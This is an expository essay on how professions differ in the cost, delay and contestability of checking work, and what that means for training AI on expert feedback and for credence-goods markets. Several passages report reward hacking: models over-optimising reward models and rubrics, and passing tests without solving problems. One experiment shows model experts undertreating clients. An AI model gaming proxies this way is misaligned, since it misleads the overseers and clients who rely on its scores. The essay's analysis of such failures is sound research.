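# Classifying professions by the cost, delay and contestability of verifying outcomes

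## What it means to check a professional's work

Verifying a piece of work means establishing whether it succeeded. A programmer can run tests and know within seconds. A doctor may wait weeks for a laboratory to confirm a diagnosis, and an adviser to a government may never learn whether the advice was good. These differences have long mattered to clients, who must decide whom to trust and pay. They now also matter to developers of artificial intelligence, because a chief way to train a model is to have it attempt a task many times and score the attempts. Developers cannot use this method when nobody can score the results, so human experts have to supply something else.

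A verifier is any procedure for deciding whether work succeeded, such as a program, a measurement, a later event or a panel of people. Engineers often use the word only for a neural network that stands in for the true check. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* uses it for both human and automatic checks, and this broader meaning is the useful one for comparing professions.

### Cost, delay and contestability

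The cost of verification is the money and skilled time that one check takes, compared with the cost of doing the work. This ratio is close to zero for a sudoku. It is close to one for translation, because anyone who really wants to verify a translated paragraph has to translate it, according to the blog post *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026). The ratio can exceed one for fact-checking, which the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives as an example, since tracing every statement in an article may take longer than writing the article did.

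OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared the time and cost of doing office work with the time and cost of checking it, using tasks collected from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the work, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's version, at a cost of $86. Checking therefore took about 27% as long and cost about 24% as much. These figures are rough because experts reported their own working times and the dollar amounts rest on median wages, which probably understate what such people charge. The tasks were also self-contained and done on a computer, so the ratios could be quite different for work that depends on meetings or confidential context.

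Preparation can make work easier to check relative to the effort of doing it. Checking a competition mathematics answer is trivial with an answer key, but without one, according to *Rethinking Verifiability*, it is almost as hard as solving the problem. Test cases similarly make code easier to check. The effort of building a verifier is therefore separate from the effort of each check, and the builder is often an expert.

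Delay is the time between the work and a usable signal of whether it succeeded. It can be long even when the check is free. Anyone can look up an election result, but a campaign strategist waits months for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) includes slow feedback in the cost of verification in its theoretical model, alongside the limits on human time. It also attributes the early commercial success of AI chat, images and short pieces of code to the fact that a person can check them in seconds. For classifying professions, it is better to keep delay and cost separate, because adding reviewers helps with a large number of checks but doesn't shorten a five-year wait for an outcome.

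Contestability is the extent to which qualified people disagree about whether the work succeeded, even when they have the same facts. Researchers measure it by inter-rater agreement, which is how often several judges reach the same verdict when they assess the same cases independently. In the GDPval exercise, experts who compared the same pieces of work agreed 71% of the time.

Raw agreement flatters judges, because some verdicts would match by accident. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. Suppose two senior lawyers read the same 100 briefs and each marks every brief as adequate or inadequate:

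| | Judge B: adequate | Judge B: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: adequate | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Judge A: inadequate | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 briefs, so the observed agreement, Po, is 0.70. Judge A passes half the briefs and judge B passes 60%. If the two had handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, both would have passed 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the briefs and both would have failed 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, which gives an agreement by chance, Pe, of 0.50. The formula, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* sets it out, is

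κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

The judges achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. For a choice between two equally likely options, the 71% agreement in GDPval would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all cases get the same verdict. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters, was 0.027, because the uniform verdicts left almost no room for agreement beyond chance. A profession in which most work passes can therefore look contentious on kappa alone, so comparisons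 should include both kappa and percentage agreement.

High agreement among judges does not prove that they are right, since people with the same training can make the same mistake. To test whether they are right, researchers need a reference standard, which is the best available statement of the truth, such as a biopsy result.

### Outcomes, proxies and luck

Many checks measure a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the outcome that matters. Passing tests is a proxy for software that serves its users, citations for research of lasting value, and a win rate for a lawyer's skill. A proxy can omit part of the outcome, and people who work to improve the proxy may improve nothing else. Catalini and colleagues use the term "counterfeit utility" for output that satisfies the measurable proxies but violates the intent behind them. An easily collected number therefore doesn't make a profession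 easy to verify. For example, a hospital can quickly count its discharged patients, but that count is weak evidence of how many are well.

Even a correctly measured outcome can mislead about the quality of a decision, because a decision that made sense given what the professional could know at the time can still turn out badly. Suppose one adviser's recommendations succeed 60% of the time and another's 40%. If each handles a single case, the chance that the better adviser succeeds and the other fails is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The reverse happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, and the two get the same result in the remaining 48%. One result each is therefore weak evidence about who is better. Reviewers can instead examine the reasoning behind each decision, but the verdict then depends again on a panel whose members can disagree.

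### How a model learns from people and from verifiers

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text. At that stage it continues text more than it answers questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows such a model completing a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida and the rights of plant breeders. Developers use several further kinds of training to turn the model into a useful assistant, and these require different things from human experts.

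In imitation learning, a professional writes a request and a good answer to it, and training adjusts the model to make each successive word of that answer more probable. Nobody has to judge the model's own output, but training gives the model only one answer to copy and no information about which other answers would have been as good, or much worse. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that copying limits a model to the level of the people it copies.

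Preference ratings require less of people, who only have to say which of two answers to the same request is better. Since human comparisons are expensive, developers use a stock of them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy" and warns that a model can over-optimise it, so that the score keeps rising when the quality does not.

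Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), replaces the reward model with an automatic verification function. The model makes several attempts at each problem in a batch, without needing a person to show it how to reach the answer. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests. The training algorithm then makes the successful kinds of attempt more probable, and the updated model starts on the next batch. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a repeated loop of generating, evaluating and updating.

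The loop uses an enormous number of checks because one pass or fail carries very little information. The model learns from the contrast between good and bad attempts at the same problem. For example, one training rule in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) gives each attempt a weight of (r − p)/p, where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and p is the share of the 16 attempts at that problem that succeeded (a tiny constant prevents division by zero). If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of +3 and each failure −1. If none or all of them succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

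One run in that paper, on a small model, used 256 problems with 16 attempts each at every step for 1,000 steps, which gave a computer about 4.1 million attempts to score. If people did the scoring at the 109 minutes and $86 per review in GDPval, it would cost about $350 million and occupy some 3,700 people for a year of 2,000 working hours. Delay is just as much of an obstacle, because each update waits for the scores of the current batch. A verifier that took one day to respond would stretch 1,000 steps to almost three years. Trainers can save something by reusing stored attempts, but *LANPO* (2025) describes the usual practice as generating thousands of attempts per round and discarding them after scoring.

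Rubrics extend this kind of training to open-ended work. A rubric is a list of grading criteria. A language model checks an answer against each criterion and combines the results into one score. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each criterion has a weight and is classed as essential, important, optional, or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake. For a memo on ending a lease, an essential criterion might be the correct notice period, and a pitfall might be reliance on a repealed statute. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cites both the use of expert-written rubrics to test high-stakes professional reasoning and methods that generate rubrics automatically. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics are flexible but depend strongly on the quality of the grader.

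A rubric is also a proxy, and a better grader cannot make up for what the rubric omits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model against one grader and then compared its answers with those of the original model. Graders using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. Stronger graders gave less credit for criteria that an answer had not met, but they could not penalise faults that the rubric did not mention. The judges were AI models, so the result shows a gap between two ways of grading, not what professionals would conclude. Still, a developer would want a professional to identify the faults that a rubric has left out.

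### What experts can supply

Professionals can therefore contribute to training in four forms:

- Demonstrations are finished pieces of work for the model to imitate.
- Labels are verdicts on particular cases: this scan shows a fracture, this draft is better than that one.
- Verifiers and rubrics are procedures that can go on scoring new attempts after the expert has left.
- Audits are examinations of results, in which experts look at high-scoring output and ask whether it is actually good.

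AI training can need one kind of help from human experts but not another. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to get checkable answers right without any human examples of reasoning, but they still needed known answers to score it. They name a reliable verifier, along with hard questions and computing power, as the key to the method. The model's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the team began training the next version, DeepSeek-R1, with thousands of example responses, which helped make its answers readable.

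The forms also differ in how their cost grows. Experts who label cases must be paid again for every new batch. A test suite or a rubric costs more at the outset but can be reused for any number of attempts at the tasks it covers. Audits must be repeated for every new model, since each may score well in new ways. A model can sometimes do part of the labelling. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommended human comparison, although their automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the experts' 71% agreement with each other.

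### Three tasks from three professions

The tasks within one profession can differ widely in how well anyone can check them. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) includes a scenario for 2035 in which radiologists spend less time on routine images and more on ambiguous cases, meetings with other specialists and conversations with patients. A biopsy can test the reading of an image, but there is no comparable test for a conversation with a patient. Checkable tasks can't necessarily be separated from the rest of the job. According to work by Garicano, Li and Wu, cited in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), AI can take a task out of a weakly connected job and narrow what remains for the person, whereas tasks that strongly support one another may stay together. It therefore makes sense to classify individual tasks and to treat the classification of a whole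 profession as a summary of them.

A program written for a coding contest is easy to check. A computer runs it against the organisers' test cases in seconds, which costs almost nothing. The rules define success as passing the tests, so the proxy is nearly the same as the outcome and contestants rarely dispute the result. Once experts have written the problem and its tests, a model can make a million attempts without further expert work. Commercial software is harder to check because its owners also care whether colleagues can maintain the code next year.

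There are several ways to check a radiologist's reading of a chest scan, none of them ideal. Suppose the radiologist reports that a small nodule is probably harmless. A colleague can read the same images within minutes, but this costs about as much as the first reading and may only produce a second opinion. A biopsy gives a much firmer answer, but it costs more and carries some risk to the patient. A follow-up scan shows whether the nodule has grown, but only after months. Doctors tend to order these tests for patients whose images already look suspicious, so the truth about many of the others is never known. Developers can use a firm result as a training label, with little room for dispute. For the remaining scans, they have to rely on radiologists' judgement.

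Advice on housing policy is expensive, slow and contentious to verify. Suppose a city asks whether it should allow taller apartment buildings near its railway stations. An adviser can write the memo in a few weeks, but developers need years to build, and interest rates, wages and migration also move rents during that time. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the new rule, and a careful evaluation could cost more than the advice did. Even complete data would not settle whether the policy succeeded, because one economist may count lower average rents as success while another asks whether the existing tenants could afford to stay. An expert can easily check the memo's arithmetic, its account of the present law and its forecast of building permits over the next twelve months. The expert can put those items into a rubric, and a model can learn to satisfy it, but a memo that meets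 every item may still recommend the wrong policy.

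## Criteria for sorting work by how well it can be checked

AI researchers, psychologists and organisation theorists have each proposed criteria for sorting work, and these only partly overlap with cost, delay and contestability. The AI researchers asked whether a model can practise a task, the psychologists whether a person can learn it from experience, and the organisation theorists how a manager can control it.

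### When a model can practise

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
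- Low noise: the verdict closely follows the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, not just to pass or fail them.

*Verifiability*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives a shorter list. The task must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. The requirement that a task be resettable, which Wei's list lacks, excludes a lot of professional work. A barrister can't argue the same case before the same jury twice, whereas a programmer can restore earlier code and try something else. A developer could build a simulated jury, but its verdict would only be a proxy for the real one.

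Karpathy argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could specify its steps, as with typing and bookkeeping. Training a model removes that need if the result can be scored. For example, nobody can write out complete rules for recognising a friend's face, but anyone who knows the friend can check the answer. When a task isn't verifiable, Karpathy expects progress to depend on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over from other training.

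### When a person can learn from experience

Psychologists identified similar conditions while debating whether experts deserve trust. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) suggested that researchers disagreed partly because those who found flawed judgement had mainly studied fields concerned with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who found skill had studied stable subjects such as physics. His review found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. He linked good performance to features such as repetitive tasks, predictable problems, available feedback and agreement among experts about what they are looking at.

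Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of his lists. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, call this mix of strong and weak skills "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. An auditor, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. This unevenness is another reason to classify tasks before professions.

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert must have long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A stock trader can get free, fast and undisputed feedback every day by looking up share prices, yet learn very little from it. Kahneman and Klein treat the future value of individual stocks as practically unpredictable, because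 the price would already reflect any public information that could predict it.

When cues are weak, consistency helps more than insight. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinical judgement with mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein also describe a 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it weighed the scores the same way every time. A model that copies experts can therefore outperform them by removing their inconsistency, but it can't remove a mistake that they make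 every time.

Feedback can also be systematically misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the cases people learn from with the cases where they apply the lesson. The two match in a "kind" environment, apart from random error, and differ systematically in a "wicked" one. The paper's example is a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores, and so never finds out how the others would have performed. If the new employees also get excellent mentors, the test will look even better. Hiring more people in the same way would not correct either error.

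Hogarth and colleagues retell the story of an early 20th-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions kept coming true because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease. He got feedback fairly soon, at little expense and with little room for dispute, but he learned the wrong lesson from it. His work would have rated as easy to verify on cost, delay and contestability.

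### What a manager can observe

Organisation theorists add that a manager can sometimes check how someone works when nobody can check the result. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, asks whether a manager can measure the output and whether the manager knows which steps produce it. In a tin-can factory, supervisors understand the steps so well that they can tell the cans will be good by watching the work. In a fashion boutique, nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but the owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns. Managers of the Apollo moon programme could check both the steps and the result, and they monitored every step because even one failure would have been too serious.

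A corporate research laboratory cannot judge its staff by their behaviour or their results. Nobody knows which behaviour leads to a breakthrough, and a discovery may take ten to fifty years to be appreciated. According to Ouchi, such organisations select people carefully, rely on their professional training and encourage rituals such as publishing in learned journals.

Ouchi's distinction also helps predict where rubrics will work. A rubric that lists the steps of good practice controls behaviour, so its value depends on how reliably those steps produce good results. Graders can assess an infection-control plan against established protocols with some confidence, but a rubric for research strategy is more likely to reward work that only looks like good research.

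An organisation that collects numbers cannot necessarily measure success. *Organizational control*, a study of employees at five levels of hierarchy, found that managers measured outputs when they needed legitimate evidence of performance, and supervised behaviour when they knew how the work should be done.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied similar questions to public agencies in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He separated outputs (what employees do each day) from outcomes (what changes as a result). In "production" agencies, managers can observe both. In "procedural" agencies, they can observe only the work, as in a peacetime army that trains but does not fight. In "craft" agencies, they can observe only the results, as in a wartime army whose commanders cannot watch individual soldiers. In "coping" agencies, they can observe neither. Sidorkin (2012), in *Professional culture and the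 coping organization*, applies this last label to schools and colleges, where managers only occasionally see a lesson and can hardly measure what students gain from it.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Cost | Delay | Contestability | Outside the three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | Many checks at once | A few seconds | Agreement on good solutions | Low noise, continuous reward |
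| Karpathy | Many attempts, automated scoring | Implied by many attempts | Not addressed | Ability to reset |
| Shanteau | Not addressed | Feedback available | Agreement on what experts observe | Predictable, repetitive tasks |
| Hogarth and colleagues | Plentiful feedback | Not addressed | Not addressed | Match between past and future cases |
| Kahneman and Klein | Enough practice | Rapid feedback | Unequivocal feedback | Valid cues |
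| Ouchi | Cheaper of two forms of control | Decades in research | Not addressed | Knowledge of the process |
| Wilson | Whether managers can observe work and results | Not addressed | Not addressed | Difference between work and results |

Contestability gets the least attention. Even when work meets Wei's condition of objective truth, people can disagree about what to test. In a blog post on the limits of verifiability, Keles asks whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system, and concludes that correctness is ultimately subjective. That goes too far for arithmetic, but it fits commercial software, where people argue about which tests to write even though a computer can then apply them without dispute.

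Cost, delay and contestability also leave out three things that affect training: whether a developer can simulate the work, how noisy or biased the verdict is, and whether the model receives the information that the expert used. Kahneman and Klein give an example of the last. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the cues by questioning the nurses about specific incidents. Some cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The blood test is a good verifier, but a model trained on hospital records could not learn from a cue that nobody had recorded. Deciding what to record would require the nurses' expertise.

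### Whether the criteria vary independently

A task can score well on one or two of the criteria and badly on the rest. The examples below cover every such mismatch:

| Professional and task | Cost | Delay | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy writer: is the joke good? | Low | Short | High |
| Credit analyst: will the company repay its ten-year bond? | Low | Long | Low |
| Car engineer: does a small change to the airbag protect the driver in a crash test? | High | Short | Low |
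| Literary translator: does the translation do justice to the novel? | High | Short | High |
| Drug developer: does the medicine reduce deaths over five years? | High | Long | Low |
| Architect: has the public square aged well? | Low | Long | High |

The criteria are separate but influence one another. During a long delay, other events affect the outcome and give people more to disagree about. Improving a task on one criterion can also make it worse on another. A drug developer can shorten the wait by measuring whether tumours shrink instead of how long patients live, but doctors may then dispute whether shrinkage is the right measure. An employer can respond to disagreement with a larger panel of judges, but this raises the cost.

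### Testing the verifier's law

Wei supports his law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Wei also points out, slow, noisy or disputed benchmarks would struggle to become popular. The benchmark record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, and can't show how much of the progress was due to verifiability.

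Keles offers prime factorisation as a counterexample. Anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors, but a wrong answer doesn't show how wrong it is, and mathematicians know of no pattern that would make the search easy for large numbers. He concludes that a model needs "verifiable progress". Wei's law partly allows for this, since it covers only solvable tasks and includes continuous reward. Wei suggests that trainers can get a continuous score by averaging passes and failures over many examples. But if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing, however quick and reliable the verifier is.

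Wei's claim that preparation makes checking easier holds up better, though how much it helps depends on the task. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones will settle many answers but not the obscure ones. An answer key also requires somebody to have solved the problem already, but some problems can be checked without one. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size. A computer can check whether they fit and measure the outer one, so Google's AlphaEvolve system could search for better solutions without knowing the best. An expert who can state a problem so that a computer can score the solutions doesn't have to solve it.

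A more general objection is that checking is not always easier than producing. Anyone can write a program that prints one word and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The usual reply is that a client can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, or ask the programmer for a proof that it does.

How hard a claim is to check depends on what the producer hands over. Suppose someone claims that 10,403 is the product of two primes. A person who receives only the number has to look for the factors, while a person who also receives the factors, 101 and 103, can check the claim almost at once. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, recommends asking a language model for an answer together with a way of verifying it, as programmers already do when they ask for code and tests. He predicts that models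 will make many checks easier, such as whether a tax return follows the rules or a legal memo cites its sources accurately. He separates these from "external" properties, which have to be checked against the world. For example, a model can check in minutes whether a medical paper is consistent, but not whether the treatment works.

Asking for proof is less useful when the claim is that a piece of work contains no faults. A security researcher can demonstrate a hole in a program, but a programmer who claims that there are none has to account for every possible input. Fixing one fault after another doesn't prove that none remain, especially if someone has an incentive to hide them. Similarly, a lawyer who finds a trap in a contract can point to the clause, and the client can read it in a minute. If the lawyer reports no trap, the client must either trust the lawyer or pay another one to read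 the whole contract.

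## Economic models of experts whose quality clients cannot see

Since the 1960s, economists have studied clients who have to take an expert's work on trust, such as a lawyer's report that a contract has no problems. Kenneth Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, argued that many peculiarities of medicine, including licensing and the expectation that doctors will put patients before profit, exist because patients can't judge what they are buying. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence" for qualities that buyers can't assess even after the purchase. Their example was an appendix operation, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased.

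Economists call such services credence goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts them with clothes, which buyers can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it.

### How a price can keep an expert honest

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) combines the earlier theories in one model. An expert diagnoses a client's problem as major or minor, then provides either an expensive treatment that cures both or a cheap one that cures only the minor problem. A dishonest expert can overtreat by using the expensive treatment on a minor problem, undertreat by using the cheap one on a major problem, which leaves the client uncured, or overcharge by billing for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one.

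Models of these markets usually rely on one of two assumptions to keep trade from breaking down, according to *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023). Under "liability", the expert has to fix the client's problem. Under "verifiability", the client can see which treatment the expert provided. "Verifiability" has a much narrower meaning here than in AI research, because a client may know exactly what the expert did and still not know whether it was necessary.

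*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) illustrates the incentives with a simple numerical example. A cure is worth 10 to the client. The expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and the cheap one 2. Half of all clients have the major problem, and a client who stays away gets 1.6. Experts announce their prices in whole numbers before the diagnosis, and their diagnoses are always right.

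With neither liability nor verifiability, a selfish expert provides the cheap treatment to everyone and bills for the expensive one. Clients expect this, and since they will be cured half the time, a visit is worth 5 minus the price to them, and they will pay no more than 3. At that price the client gains 2 on average and the expert gains 1. Honest treatment would cost 4 on average and cure everyone, for a total gain of 6, so the lack of trust halves the total gain.

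If clients can see the treatment, the expert can no longer overcharge and simply chooses whichever treatment brings more profit:

| Price of expensive treatment | Price of cheap treatment | Profit on each | What the expert does | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2 and 1 | Overtreats every minor problem | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 and 2 | Undertreats every major problem | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 and 1 | Has no reason to cheat | 5 |

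If P is the higher price and p the lower, the expert has no reason to cheat when P − 6 = p − 2, or P − p = 4, so that the difference in price equals the difference in cost. Clients who know the costs can work this out and will avoid experts whose prices differ by any other amount, so competition should lead experts to set prices that give them no reason to cheat. The argument also assumes that an expert who earns the same either way will choose to be honest.

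Liability works without a special pair of prices. If the client can't see the treatment but the expert must provide a cure, the expert will bill everyone for the expensive treatment. The expert then has no reason to overtreat, because the bill stays the same and the cheap treatment costs less to provide. Treatment costs experts 4 on average, so they can charge 5 and make an average profit of 1. Clients with minor problems pay too much, but everyone gets the right treatment and the total gain is again 6.

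These results also require clients to be alike and to stay with the expert who diagnosed them. In the working-paper version, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2001) show that economists had found various inefficiencies by relaxing one condition or another.

### Tests in the laboratory and at the dentist

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory with 936 participants, who traded as sellers and buyers. They varied whether sellers were liable, whether buyers could verify the treatment, whether sellers could build a reputation, and whether they competed. In theory, either liability or verifiability is enough to make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability had a crucial effect and verifiability at best a minor one. Reputation had little influence. Competition reduced prices and increased trade, but it did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable.

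One likely reason, as Erlei notes, is that verifiability helps only if experts set the right pair of prices, and human experts often don't. His own experiments used single-round markets with four experts and four clients, played by people, language models or both. Liability again improved the human markets, but verifiability did not. When models played both sides without liability, no transaction succeeded, because model experts set aggressive prices and model clients didn't trust them. Human markets did better than the theory predicts, partly because some experts were honest at their own expense.

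Models that had data from earlier human markets set sensible prices under verifiability, which attracted clients, but they then undertreated many of them. Erlei got better results when human experts chose a goal for the model acting for them and clients could see that goal. Experts who chose goals other than pure self-interest won clients from those who chose pure self-interest.

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, so they knew the right recommendation in advance, as researchers do in laboratory experiments. The dentists recommended treatment in 28% of the visits. Those with spare capacity did so more often, which suggests that money was one motive. An ordinary patient could not have detected the unnecessary recommendations without already knowing that no treatment was needed.

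Some of those dentists may have made honest mistakes. *Doing Less for More* (2025) separates deliberate undertreatment from undertreatment caused by misdiagnosis. In its model, diagnostic errors increase mistreatment when most experts are unscrupulous. When almost all experts are ethical, errors reduce mistreatment because clients become more sceptical and the remaining opportunists have to recommend more truthfully. The paper also notes that limited diagnostic ability can partly excuse an expert from liability.

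Liability was the remedy that worked best in the laboratory, but it depends on a court being able to judge the outcome. A court can order a garage to repair a car that still won't start, but it would struggle to decide whether a housing adviser had failed, because the results come late and remain in dispute. Liability is therefore weakest where outcomes take a long time to appear and are contested, which is also where clients are least able to protect themselves.

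### When an employer can measure only part of the job

The credence-goods models treat a cure as a single result. Most professional jobs have several parts, and an employer may be able to measure only some of them. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied how an employer should pay for such work.

Suppose a legal clinic employs a lawyer to file claims, which it can count, and to advise clients, which it can't measure. The lawyer spends x hours a week on filing and y hours on advice, and finds both equally tiring. She will willingly work 40 hours for her salary. Deviating from 40 hours has a personal cost equivalent to 5(x + y − 40)² dollars. If the clinic adds a bonus of b dollars for each hour's worth of filing, she chooses x and y to maximise

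b·x − 5(x + y − 40)².

With no bonus, she works 40 hours and is willing to divide them as the clinic asks. With any bonus, moving an hour from advice to filing earns her b dollars and leaves her total hours, and therefore her personal cost, unchanged, so she moves all her hours to filing. She then extends her week until another hour of filing costs her as much as it pays, which happens when 10(x − 40) = b. She gives no advice whether the bonus is $20, which produces 42 hours of filing, or ten cents, which produces 40 hours and 36 seconds.

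Suppose claims are worthless without good advice, so that x hours on claims and y hours on advice produce work worth 5·x·y dollars. Splitting 40 hours evenly produces $2,000 of value a week, while either bonus reduces the value to zero. The clinic should therefore pay a flat salary, even though it can accurately measure half the job.

The result is extreme because the lawyer's hours are perfectly interchangeable between tasks. If she cared about her clients, or if too much filing bored her, a small bonus would shift only some of her time. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest grouping tasks into jobs by how easily the employer can measure them. One lawyer could file claims and receive a bonus, while another gave advice for a salary.

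Training a model on a proxy resembles paying a bonus for measured work, because a coding model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Catalini and colleagues also make this connection, citing Holmström and Milgrom on how strong incentives for measured work lead people to neglect unmeasured work.

The comparison fails where it assumes that the second task will get no effort. The lawyer stops giving advice because it takes time from work that earns a bonus. A language model doesn't have to divide its time between tasks, and training on one skill may improve another. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became better at reasoning when its developers rewarded checkable answers, although its writing was hard to read. Theory alone can't predict whether an unrewarded quality will improve or deteriorate, so it has to be measured.

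The remedies also differ. A clinic can abolish the bonus and still get 40 hours of useful work, whereas removing a model's reward ends that kind of training. However, a developer who notices that a model has learned the wrong thing can return to an earlier copy and retrain it with a better reward.

### When work becomes cheaper than checking

Catalini and colleagues extend the problem to a whole economy in which machines do more and more of the work. They rank tasks from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1) and give each one two costs:

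cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w · t / S

K is computing power, combined with the knowledge available for training. The letter w stands for the expert's wage, t for the delay before the truth about the work emerges, and S for the expert's experience. Delay makes verification expensive even if the check itself takes minutes, because the expert remains responsible for any mistake until it comes to light. Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the human wage. They can afford to verify it when the cost is below a budget, B, which depends on how much a failure would cost them. This gives four zones:

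| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate but not cheaper to check, so firms become able to automate work that they can't afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues name corporate strategy, macroeconomic policy and venture capital as fields where auditing would usually cost too much. They see the main danger in these fields as work that looks successful on short-term measures but fails years later.

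Verification can also become more expensive because of what they call the "missing junior loop". Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, and these are the first tasks that firms automate. In the simplified model, experience eventually settles at

S = (routine work + practice) / rate of forgetting.

Suppose people spend 0.5 of their time on routine work and 0.1 on practice such as simulations, and experience fades at a rate of 0.05 per period. S is then 12. If automation reduces routine work to 0.2, S falls to 6. With the wage and the budget both set at 1, experts can then afford to check work only if its results appear within 6 periods, down from 12, although the tasks haven't changed. People would have to raise their practice time from 0.1 to 0.4 to reverse this.

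Some evidence supports the first part of this mechanism. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19% in an August 2026 update. Fewer junior jobs do not prove there will be fewer competent checkers in ten years, since firms could train people in other ways. More direct evidence comes from Matthew Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, which Catalini and colleagues also cite. He found that trainee surgeons had to resort to "shadow learning", outside the normal route, to acquire essential skills.

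Catalini and colleagues prove that, under their formulas, the automatable share of tasks approaches 100% as computing power grows, and the verified share can never exceed what the verification budget allows. They also derive the level at which experience settles. But they take the growth of computing power, the wage and the verification budget as given, and assume that human routine work shrinks as automation spreads. Most importantly, K appears in the cost to automate but not in the cost to verify, so the widening gap between the two is largely built into the model.

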